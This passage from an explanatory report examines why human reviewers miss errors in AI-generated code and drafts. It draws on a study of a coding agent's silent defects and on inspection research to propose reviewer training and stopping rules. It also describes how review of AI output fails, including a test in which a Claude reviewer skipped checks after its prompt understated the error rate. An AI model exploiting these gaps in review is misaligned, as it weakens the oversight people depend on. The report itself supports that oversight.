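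The 74% is probably too high, because people who don't think of the right test may also be worse at interpreting one. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Code that was already in view

The classification counts a missing test as a search failure, but the faulty code was open in the editor the whole time, and a careful reader could have found the defect by comparing the code with the requirements. If a participant read the faulty line, understood it and accepted it, that was a decision failure, even though the log shows only that they ran no useful test. There were therefore at most 34 search failures and at least five decision failures.

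Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but the published analysis covers general measures, such as fixations per minute, and gives no dwell times for the faulty lines. A cued test, for example on the line that handles refunds, could have checked the classification.

Many programmers would probably have accepted the line. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Participants only had to judge whether the assertion in front of them was right, so no search was needed. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and accepted 74% of the correct ones. Those rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.6, which is very poor, and a criterion of about 0.3, which means participants leaned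 towards accepting.

One function returned the items that two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion gave a false alarm whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants rejected the assertion. Like the silent defects, it looked reasonable and failed only on particular inputs.

Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud. The programmers judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they did so to confirm an existing suspicion. If people look for counterexamples mainly when they are already suspicious, they may never try the test that would expose an error in code that looks right. Some of the 34 search failures may have begun with a quick judgment that the code was fine. Telling such reviewers to test more might only produce additional generic tests.

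The classification also depends on how the researchers coded the records. One researcher coded all 216 messages to the agent and the participants' test code, and a second independently coded 24% of the material. They agreed 75% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. This agreement was on the coding of messages and test code, so it doesn't directly measure how reliably the researchers placed each case at a stage. Anyone can check whether an input exposes a defect by running it through the faulty code, much as Basili and Selby did with their recorded inputs. Judging whether a participant recognised what the output meant takes more interpretation. Reclassifying two or three cases could therefore change the balance between decision and correction failures, but search failures would remain by far the largest group unless many participants had read and understood the faulty lines.

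### Recognised but not repaired

A *correction failure* belongs to Drury's "respond" function, in which the inspector acts on the verdict. To fix the billing defect, a participant had to notice that the total was wrong, change how the code handled refunds and check the new version. The supplied checks passed before the repair and could still pass after a bad one, so a participant who made a bad repair and didn't rerun the test that had revealed the defect had no warning that it was still there.

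Reviewers failed to correct only four of the 30 defects they recognised, perhaps because the defects the researchers had planted were small and local. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied repair on its own, with 917 students in an introductory programming course. The students asked an AI system for code and saw it fail tests, so they didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. Some bugs occurred naturally, often because the student's request was unclear. In other cases, the researchers' software inserted a small bug into the AI system's correct code before showing the code to the student.

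When the first code a student received contained an inserted bug and the student chose to edit it, the edits produced working code 92% of the time, compared with 63% for natural bugs. The median repair changed four characters for an inserted bug and 24 for a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison of difficulty, because inserted bugs appeared only after the AI system had solved the task. A review test built from small planted defects may still underestimate how often people fail to repair natural ones. Unlike the participants with silent defects, the students had tests that showed whether a repair had worked.

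### What changed in the second round

Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Relevant check | 50% | 63% |
| Revealing evidence | 42% | 57% |
| Defect recognised | 31% | 54% |
| Defect resolved, by any route | 28% | 51% |

After adjusting for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found significant gains in recognition (p = 0.005) and resolution (p = 0.009), but not in relevant checks (p = 0.170) or revealing evidence (p = 0.078). Cases with revealing evidence rose from 15 to 20, and misreadings of that evidence fell from four to one. Each change accounts for roughly half of the gain in recognition, so the counts don't support the conclusion that participants improved only at judging evidence, not at finding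 it. Both changes involve very few cases.

The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Between the rounds, participants saw their results, and many learned that they had approved faulty code. They had also practiced with the interface and the agent on three tasks. No group did the second round without feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice or show how well feedback works as training.

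The tasks also differed between rounds. The researchers balanced the order of the two task sets and adjusted for task in their analysis, but each task supplied only about six silent-defect cases per round, so the reviewers who received each task could have differed by chance.

Suspicion may explain part of the gain. One participant said that failing a task made them think there might be "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly afterwards. People might not stay that suspicious in ordinary work, where nobody is setting traps. The success measure also covers only the planted defects, so it doesn't show whether participants became more likely to change correct code.

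### Confidence, time and gaze

Participants had little sense of which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly after the feedback, from 4.17 to 4.09. Basili and Selby had found similar overconfidence four decades earlier, when professionals estimated that they had found 75% of the faults in a program but had found about 50%. A team can't safely use a reviewer's confidence to decide which code needs a second look.

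Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make people feel they have been thorough.

The time data are similarly hard to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Longer checking may have helped, but anyone who found a defect also needed time to repair it. Requiring reviewers to spend at least ten minutes would therefore not necessarily produce the same catch rate.

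General gaze measures did not reliably indicate whether participants resolved a defect. Across all cases, participants made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they resolved the defect (147, compared with 167), but the difference was reversed among the 16 who resolved one defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish resolved from unresolved cases.

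### After a visible failure

In preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues expected a failed check to have the same effect on the next task. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.046).

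These figures are fragile. They come from 12 and six participants respectively and add up to 13 resolved defects out of 35, but elsewhere the paper gives a combined rate of 40%, which would be 14. If the missing case belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%, and the difference would no longer be significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples (p ≈ 0.14). The six participants also always met the silent defect in the last task of a round, when they may have been more tired.

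Visible failures had no detectable effect overall on whether participants resolved silent defects. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. This comparison is also weak, since everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. The researchers call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

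### Six defects with very different catch rates

The overall resolution rate of 39% conceals large differences between the tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | What exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend a second class | One person checks in to two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
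| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | Two readings appear out of time order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Tags | Separates tags that differ only in capitals | "HIIT" and "hiit" both appear | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

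The billing task explicitly requires the code to handle refunds, so a participant who tried each kind of transaction would have exposed the defect. To expose the defect in the class times, participants had to think of testing the exact boundary between two classes. This fits the finding of Teasley and colleagues that people mostly test what the specification describes, although six tasks are too few to establish the pattern. It suggests that telling reviewers to test every stated requirement would help them find defects like the one in billing, while prompting them to try values at the limits would help with the boundary defect.

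The researchers planted the six defects in single functions, and participants typically spent six to ten minutes on each task. Even if the six were a random sample of the silent defects a coding agent might produce, the 39% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

Real agents change many files at once, and the defects they introduce may depend on code that the reviewer has never seen. Reviewers would then find it harder to think of the right test, which would probably increase search failures. Test results could also be harder to interpret and defects harder to repair, so the small shares of decision and correction failures in this study may not hold for larger projects.

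## Training reviewers

Most of the programmers who missed the coding agent's hidden defects never ran an input that would have exposed the defects, so practice at choosing inputs might have helped more of them than lessons in interpreting results. Inspection researchers have tested search training and decision training separately, mostly with aircraft parts, lenses and X-ray images. Applying their results to AI-written text and code is an extrapolation, but it is useful for planning a course.

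### Practice at searching

A person who searches a page at random loses track of where they have looked and goes over some places twice, while someone who works through it in a fixed order covers each place once. Given just enough time to look at every place once, the systematic searcher covers the whole page and the random searcher covers 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, of it. With twice the time, the random searcher still reaches only 86%.

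*Can we Train Humans to be Systematic Inspectors?* reports that earlier inspection research also found systematic search more effective. One teaching aid is a pointer that moves across the item along a systematic path for the inspector to follow. *Use of job aid to promote systematic search* (Koenig, Gramopadhye and Melloy, 2002) reports that such aids have improved inspection, but that researchers had confirmed this for the pointer only under limited conditions. A reviewer of a drafted note could follow a similar path by checking every number against the record, then going down the record to find anything the note omits.

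Practice can also enlarge the *visual lobe*, the area in which a person can notice a fault without moving their eyes. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993) describes five training experiments by Drury's group at Buffalo, in which engineering students inspected a computer image of an aircraft's skin. In one, four groups of six students searched for four types of fault before and after training. Two groups practised noticing loose rivets or dents that flashed up for 0.3 seconds away from where they were looking. A third group practised with an irrelevant cross, and the fourth spent the time on word processing. The table shows how much less time the groups took to find each type of fault after training (a minus sign means they took longer).

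| Practice | Loose rivets | Rivet cracks | Dents | Corrosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rivets | 51% | 41% | 15% | 16% |
| Dents | 14% | 13% | 42% | 48% |
| Irrelevant cross | 6% | 19% | 16% | 26% |
| Word processing | 4% | 5% | −5% | −13% |

The benefit carried over mainly to similar faults, so practice on rivets did little to improve the search for dents. Faster search raises the catch rate when time is short. The slow searcher in the earlier example caught 48% of errors in 14 seconds. Cutting mean search time by 40% would raise the catch rate to 63%, provided the reviewer kept searching for the full 14 seconds.

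*Training on a difficult search task improves untrained easier search as well* also found that people missed less than half as many targets after several days of practice on a hard search task. Their misses also halved on an easier task they hadn't practised.

This kind of practice suits errors that look distinctive, such as a dose without a unit. A false statement usually looks like a true one, so reviewers can't learn to spot it in their peripheral vision. For most errors in text, teaching reviewers to check in a fixed order is more promising.

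### Feedback on where people looked

In another Buffalo experiment, 24 students practised searching with different kinds of feedback and then took a test without any. One group saw figures for how much of the area they had covered and how often they had looked at the same place twice. Another saw their search path on the screen as they worked, and a third learned their speed and accuracy after each round. The table compares each group's results before and after practice.

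| Feedback during practice | Time before stopping | Area covered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5% | +2% | −1% |
| Coverage and overlap figures | −50% | −7% | −8% |
| Search path on screen | −35% | +2% | +2% |
| Speed and accuracy | −51% | −1% | −1% |

Feedback on speed and accuracy made participants faster, but no group detected significantly more faults, so the FAA report's conclusion that such feedback improves performance holds only for speed. This feedback would suit reviewers who catch enough errors but take too long. For reviewers who miss too many, the coverage figures could be harmful, because the students who saw them wasted fewer looks but also covered less of the area. A trainer who shows people their coverage should also show them the errors they missed.

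Eye trackers allow more exact feedback, but experiments on whether it helps have had conflicting results. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski found that radiologists did better when they reconsidered the places where their eyes had rested longest. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, found no reliable benefit in six experiments with 109 people.

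Drew and Williams asked people to find a faint shape hidden in an outdoor scene or a textured image. In three of the experiments, people could press a key for feedback showing which areas they had or hadn't looked at. In the first of these, accuracy (hits minus false alarms) was 0.46 without feedback and 0.45 or 0.42 with it, depending on the type of feedback. In another experiment, a grey cover hid the scene and cleared only where the person looked. This made searches much longer, but accuracy stayed at about 0.5.

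One experiment did find a benefit. After answering, people saw the ten areas they had viewed least and could change their answer. Accuracy was 0.79 with this feedback and 0.66 without it. But when a target was present, it was in those areas only about 8% of the time, so the feedback can't explain most of the gain. The benefit also disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, and they regard the original result as a false positive.

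The difference in feedback may explain the conflict with the 1990 study. Wu and Wolfe distinguish between telling radiologists that they have not looked at a region and telling them that they looked at a spot for a long time without reporting it. The radiologists in 1990 received the second kind of feedback, which can help with recognition and decision failures. Drew and Williams gave people the first kind, which can help only with search failures.

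Neither study shows that gaze feedback trains people, because participants received it during the task itself. The Buffalo students took their final test without feedback, but they were no better at detecting faults after seeing their search paths. For reviewers of AI output, activity logs may be more useful than gaze data. A reviewer who learns from a log that they never opened the medication record has a specific check to make next time.

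### Lists of likely errors

A course for AI reviewers might begin with a list of the mistakes AI systems often make. Drury's group tested the equivalent for aircraft inspection. They told one group of students which defect was most common and, in one scenario, where it was likely to be. They told a second group about the aircraft's history, for example that it had carried chemicals and flown from a coastal airport, which makes corrosion likely. A third group received both kinds of information, and a fourth received neither.

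When the information was about corrosion, the students who heard only about the specific defect detected 9% fewer faults than before, almost entirely because they missed more rivet defects. When it was about rivets, the students given both kinds of information detected 10% more faults, but unexpectedly the gain came from other types of fault. According to the FAA report, researchers need to know much more before they can recommend such guidance with confidence. A trainer who warns reviewers about invented citations should therefore also test whether they begin to miss other errors, such as wrong dates.

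### Learning to judge errors

The two remaining Buffalo experiments trained decision. In the first, students learned to classify rivets by roundness, flatness and edge smoothness, beginning with single defects and moving on to combinations. Six students read the correct classification beside each example (passive training). Another six entered their own classification and then learned at once whether it was right (active training).

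The second experiment used patches of corrosion. Students combined its density, amount and colour into a single judgment of low, moderate or high severity. Again, six students trained passively and six actively. In both experiments, students then judged defects shown in the centre of the screen, and after that judged defects they first had to find.

| Test | Correct after passive training | Correct after active training |
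|---|---|---|
| Rivet in the centre of the screen | 79% | 84% |
| Rivet that students had to find | 71% | 86% |
| Corrosion in the centre of the screen | 77% | 88% |
| Corrosion that students had to find | 74% | 86% |

Active training roughly halved the errors in three of the four tests. It requires little more than passive training, since trainees see the same examples and only have to answer before seeing the solution. But the groups were small. No untrained group took the tests either, so the experiments can't show how much either course improved on no training. All the rivets that students classified were defective, so the test couldn't measure whether the training made students reject sound ones.

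Active and passive trainees took equally long to find the defects, so answering actively gave no extra help with search. The FAA report infers that decision training does not improve search, but the result doesn't support this because both groups had decision training.

An AI-written claim can have several attributes, each of which can be right or wrong. For example, a draft may say that a patient stopped taking a drug in March because of nausea. A reviewer who checks the drug and the date but not the reason may accept a false explanation. A trainer can start with claims that contain one wrong attribute, then mix claims with different wrong attributes. The trainee should state which attribute is wrong before seeing the answer.

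Rebsamen and colleagues based their training for lens inspectors on similar ideas. In one 45-minute session, 30 new recruits studied typical examples of five kinds of defect, then identified further examples that differed from these to varying degrees. Half received the correct answer after each lens, and the other half only after each block of lenses. Immediate feedback helped only in the first block. By the end of the session, more than 85% of the recruits' answers were correct.

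Another 30 recruits learned to grade the severity of defects on a four-point scale. Half compared each defect with a printed yardstick, while the others saw the yardstick once and then graded from memory, with feedback. The memory group did better in an immediate test, but the difference had disappeared 48 hours later. Both groups had trouble mainly with the two middle grades. For AI review, this suggests spending more practice on borderline claims than on obvious errors.

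### Longer programmes

Rebsamen and colleagues then combined these exercises in a 12-month course for 15 factory employees. After 20 hours on the basic rules, the trainees alternated between training and production work. The practice lenses became gradually harder to inspect, and later ones no longer had marks pointing out the defects. Trainees could repeat each set until they got more than 90% right.

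Four times during the course, the trainees inspected 26 new lenses and recorded whether each one had a defect and whether it was acceptable. This let the researchers track detection and decision separately. After six months, the trainees judged good lenses as accurately as seven experts did, but they noticed fewer defects and rejected fewer bad lenses. At the end of the year, quality checks on the production line found error rates of 2.19% for the trainees and 1.69% for the experts. The study had no comparison group that worked for the year without the course, so ordinary practice may explain part of the trainees' progress.

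Ghylin and colleagues studied training on a larger scale, with 416 airport screeners. Of these, 82 had trained for an average of about 29 hours (88 sessions of 20 minutes) on X-Ray Tutor, a program that adapts to each trainee. The other 334 had job experience but had not used the program. They all judged 40 X-ray images of passengers' bags, half of which contained a home-made bomb. The researchers measured overall detection with A′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The untrained screeners averaged 0.58 and the trained screeners 0.87.

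For security reasons, the researchers multiplied all detection figures by an undisclosed constant, so the untrained screeners' true score may have been further from chance than 0.58. If they did at least as well as chance, and no average exceeded 1, the true scores were between 0.50 and 0.67 for the untrained group and between 0.75 and 1.00 for the trained group. The trained group did clearly better throughout these ranges.

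The researchers also fitted the time curve described earlier to each screener's responses, and it fit well, with an average r² of 0.82 for hits and 0.80 for false alarms. Trained screeners took an average of 5.7 seconds when they detected a bomb, compared with 9.1 for the untrained group, and both their search time and their non-search time were shorter. Training accounted for about 8% of the variation in search time and 6% of the variation in non-search time.

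Neither time differed significantly on false alarms, but this comparison included only 32 of the trained screeners. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than five usable responses, which removed 61% of the trained group and 10% of the untrained group. So most of the trained screeners had raised very few false alarms on the 20 safe bags. This count does not depend on the secret constant, and it suggests that the trained group did not detect more bombs simply by rejecting more bags.

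The study can't prove that the program caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign screeners to the two groups at random. The trained screeners may already have been more able or more motivated. Their shorter times show only that they searched and decided faster. It remains unknown how many of the extra detections came from better search and how many from better judgment.

*Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004) reports a much smaller gain from six months of training. Eight radiographers, who take X-rays but usually leave their interpretation to radiologists, looked for lung nodules on 120 chest X-rays before and after a course in interpreting such images. Their miss rate fell from 47% to 42%. Eight radiologists missed 41%, and eight people with no experience missed 45%.

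In every group, most misses were decision failures, so the course addressed the right stage. But the study had eight radiographers and no untrained group that took the test twice, so the fall of five percentage points could be due to chance or familiarity with the test. The small gap between radiologists and novices also suggests that miss rates alone are a poor measure of skill, since novices may have missed less by marking more healthy tissue.

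### Testing a course for AI reviewers

None of these experiments trained people on AI output. The programmers who reviewed the coding agent's work improved in their second round, but that study had no comparison group. A team can get better evidence by training half its reviewers, testing everyone, and then training the rest.

The test should count false alarms, because any course about errors may just make people more suspicious. It should also include kinds of error that the course left out. The students who practised on rivets improved much less on dents, and reviewers who practise on wrong doses may remain poor at finding omissions. The team should repeat the test after a month or more, because reviewers may need the skill for years. Rebsamen and colleagues' recruits remembered the severity grades, but they were tested after only 48 hours.

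Gramopadhye and Wilson (1997) warn in *Noise, feedback training, and visual inspection performance* that gains from feedback training in a controlled setting may not carry over to the workplace. At least one of the tests should therefore take place at the reviewer's usual desk, with the usual deadlines.

### A plan for search failures

Suppose that clinicians miss errors in AI-drafted notes but recognise most of them in a cued test, and the logs show that they seldom opened the patient's record. Two one-hour sessions might run as follows:

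1. The trainer demonstrates a fixed route through the note and the record. It covers medicines, allergies, test results and follow-up, and ends with a pass through the record for anything the note leaves out.
2. Trainees review ten short notes, each with zero to two seeded errors. After each note, they see which errors they missed, which sound statements they challenged and which sources they left closed.
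3. In the second session, feedback comes after every fifth note and then stops. This follows advice in the FAA report to give frequent feedback at first and reduce it gradually.
4. Trainees take a test with new notes and some new kinds of error, in the time they would have at work.

Programmers would review code by working through a list of the stated requirements and the values at their limits. For practice, a trainer could give them short functions with known defects and ask for an input that makes each function fail.

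A fixed route may not be enough for reviewers who read the faulty line without taking it in. They could write the value from the record beside the value in the draft before moving on. This resembles the questions that helped participants in Hacker and colleagues' study detect errors of meaning.

### A plan for decision failures

Now suppose that reviewers open the right source but still accept false claims in the cued test. Search practice would waste their time. A course in judgment could use single claims, each beside the evidence needed to check it:

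1. The team agrees on a written standard, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable claims. Otherwise, the course will teach the trainer's personal taste.
2. Trainees judge claims with one possible fault, such as a wrong date, a wrong cause or too much certainty. They give a verdict and a reason, then see the correct answer immediately.
3. The trainer mixes the faults and adds borderline cases. At least half the claims are sound, and some of these look surprising.
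4. Trainees review whole documents, in which they also have to search.

Some reviewers are good at telling false claims from true ones but demand too much evidence before objecting. They need fewer examples and more information about the consequences of their decisions. A trainer can show them their misses and false alarms together and explain how much harm each kind of mistake does.

When a reviewer is poor at both search and decision, training should start with the weaker of the two, provided the training courses for each are equally effective and cost the same.

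## Pace, stopping and rare errors

Changing how long reviewers spend on each item is easier than training them, but the catch-rate curves showed that extra time mainly helps reviewers who search slowly and does little for those who judge poorly.

### More time on each item

People often stop before they have looked everywhere. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before deciding it shows no lesion. It also attributes 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography to radiologists never searching the area containing the lesion.

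A manager might respond by setting a minimum time for each item. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried this by giving people "speeding tickets" when they answered a search task too quickly. People took longer to say no target was present, but were no more accurate. They may have made up their minds, stopped looking and waited until they could answer without a penalty. A reviewer who has to wait a minute before the "approve" button works can do the same.

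Controlling what people look at may work better than controlling when they answer. In the experiments on segmented images, showing the parts of each image in quick succession improved accuracy. Software could similarly show a drafted note one claim at a time, each beside its source, although this would make it harder to notice contradictions between claims that are far apart.

### When to stop checking

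*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop searching as a trade-off between the time saved and the risk of missing the target. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo turns this trade-off into a formula for checking AI drafts, based on the search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error, and that a reviewer takes k minutes on average to find an error that is there. If the reviewer checks for V minutes, the chance of missing it is exp(−V/k). An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is then

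cost = V + qR + q(c − R) × exp(−V/k)

Another minute of checking reduces the last term by about q(c − R)/k × exp(−V/k). The reviewer should continue as long as this saving is more than the minute it costs. Setting the saving equal to one minute gives

threshold = k/(c − R)

best checking time = k × ln(q/threshold)

If the error rate is below the threshold, even the first minute of checking is not worth the time, so the reviewer should not check at all.

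With k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the loss from an escaped error is ten hours, and the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
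| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 8.5 |

For a reviewer who follows the rule, a more accurate AI saves checking time, but the number of errors let through does not fall until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors quicker to find reduces both checking time and the number of errors let through. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time at an error rate of 10% drops to about 8 minutes, and half as many errors get through.

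The rule works only if the reviewer has a good idea of the error rate. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 10% will check for less than a minute and miss 85% of the errors. This mistake adds an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time later lost to errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes. Justifying a decision to skip the check also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a team would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

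The model leaves out false alarms and decision failures, so a reviewer who finds an error always recognises it. Multiplying the chance of finding the error by D adds decision failures to the model. If D is 0.5, the threshold doubles to 1.7% and the best checking time at an error rate of 10% falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. Errors that escape rise from 8.5 to 58 per 1,000 drafts, and no amount of checking could bring them below 50. A reviewer with poor judgment should therefore check for less time, because each minute catches fewer errors, and the team should spend the time saved on improving that judgment.

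The formula also assumes random search, in which returns diminish from the start. A reviewer who works through a fixed checklist, with errors equally likely on every line, gains the same from each line until the list is finished. The best choice is then to check either everything or nothing. With the figures above, a 15-minute checklist is worth completing if more than 15/590, or 2.5%, of drafts contain an error. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* (2007) derives stopping times for systematic search in factory-style inspection.

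Lijo tested the predictions on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures each. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. When the prompt gave the true rate as 2%, the model checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. When the prompt gave a true rate of 10% or more, the model always checked every figure. When the prompt gave the rate as 3% but it was really 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure.

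This shows how a misleading accuracy figure can cause search failures in an AI reviewer that was told the exact penalty for each mistake. People rarely know the exact penalties, and their response to rare errors seems to involve more than weighing penalties.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search simulated baggage for targets and varied the *prevalence*, the share of bags that contained one. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

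Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

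| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible. But the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and read all the cases in about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That makes prevalence the most likely explanation for the misses in the clinic, but the design can't rule out the other differences.

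Detection depends more on how often each kind of target appears than on overall prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a computer game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees invented citations may therefore still miss a kind of error that an AI system makes once in a thousand drafts, such as naming the wrong leg.

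### Less search or a stricter criterion

In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two causes of the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people may give up sooner, which causes more search failures. They may also want more evidence before calling an item a target, which causes more decision failures.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Expertise made no detectable difference. The size of the shift may be exaggerated because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

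This does not show that the cause lies mainly in the decision stage, because Caruso and colleagues calculated the criterion from answers to the whole task, and shorter searches can also make it look stricter. Eye tracking can help separate the two causes. Peltier and Becker (2016) distinguished targets that people never inspected from targets that they inspected but did not recognise. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as linking rarity to both earlier stopping and a stricter criterion.

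Their own eye-tracking experiment found both kinds of miss. In it, 32 students searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. The students never looked at 18% of the targets and looked at another 14% without reporting them, for a total miss rate of 32%. This gives an S of about 0.82 and a D of about 0.83, although some of the failures counted in D could be recognition failures. The experiment did not include common targets for comparison, so it does not show how much rarity contributed to each kind of miss.

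Early stopping probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare errors. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), which used eye tracking and rapid sequences of images, attributes such misses to perception. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* points to how much an item must stand out before a person examines it. If so, someone could search for the full time and still miss an error because it didn't stand out enough.

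### Reviewing AI output that is usually right

As an AI system improves, its remaining errors become rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. The number of errors that escape can still fall. In the baggage experiment, people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, which is 35 misses per 1,000 bags. When 1% of the bags contained one, they missed 30%, which is 3 per 1,000. Even a reviewer who follows the stopping rule will miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, as the table of checking times shows.

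People don't set their effort according to how much harm an error would do. If an AI drafts both meeting summaries and drug orders, and errors are equally rare in both, a reviewer may get used to skimming both. The rule would set a much lower threshold for the drug orders, because an error there does more harm (c is higher).

The low-prevalence effect is also why a test with many seeded errors can overstate how well reviewers perform at work. A tester can check for this by slipping a few of the test items into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did.

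The effect might be weaker for people reviewing AI outputs than these experiments suggest, because reviewers seldom learn at once whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made the shift in criterion much larger. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. In one study of road hazards that they cite, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, the opposite happens, and people include more doubtful cases in a category as examples of it become rarer. A reviewer who judges single claims might therefore begin to reject sound ones. But the hospital study found a large effect even though radiologists rarely learn immediately whether a screening decision was right, so a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent the effect.

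### Stopping after the first error

A reviewer may stop looking after finding the first error, like the aircraft inspector who moved on after finding one crack. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*, but earlier studies disagreed about whether people stop early. In one study of lung CT scans, adding an obvious nodule did not significantly change the total reading time, but readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

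In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated search time from the time people spend reporting what they find. They hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and asked people to click on every face. Each picture had an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. They mainly compared how often people found the same hard face with and without an easy one in the picture.

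| Participants | Hard face alone | Hard face with an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people without radiology training | 58% | 48% |
| 18 radiologists | 69% | 50% |

The untrained participants searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up on a picture in which they had found nothing, and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face but missed the hard one. The experiment allowed an average of 30 seconds per picture, so they had time to spare. False alarms occurred on only 3% to 5% of pictures.

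A rough calculation suggests that the shorter search could explain most of the difference. If people find hard faces at random and at a constant rate, finding 58% of them in 16.5 seconds implies finding 49% in 12.8 seconds, close to the 48% observed. The same calculation predicts 47% for the radiologists, against 50% observed. The calculation ignores differences between people and any errors of judgment, so the close match may be partly luck.

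People who searched longer after finding an easy face also found more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54). But more careful people may both search longer and be better at spotting hard faces, so the correlation does not prove that searching longer helped. Other causes probably contribute to these misses too. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment with simple letter displays in which 38% of such misses were search failures, while another 24% seemed to occur because the first target was occupying people's working memory.

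When people review AI outputs, the simplest precaution is to have them mark any error and finish the check before they repair anything. If they send a draft back after the first error, whoever receives the corrected version should check all of it, because nobody has read the rest yet.

### Long sessions

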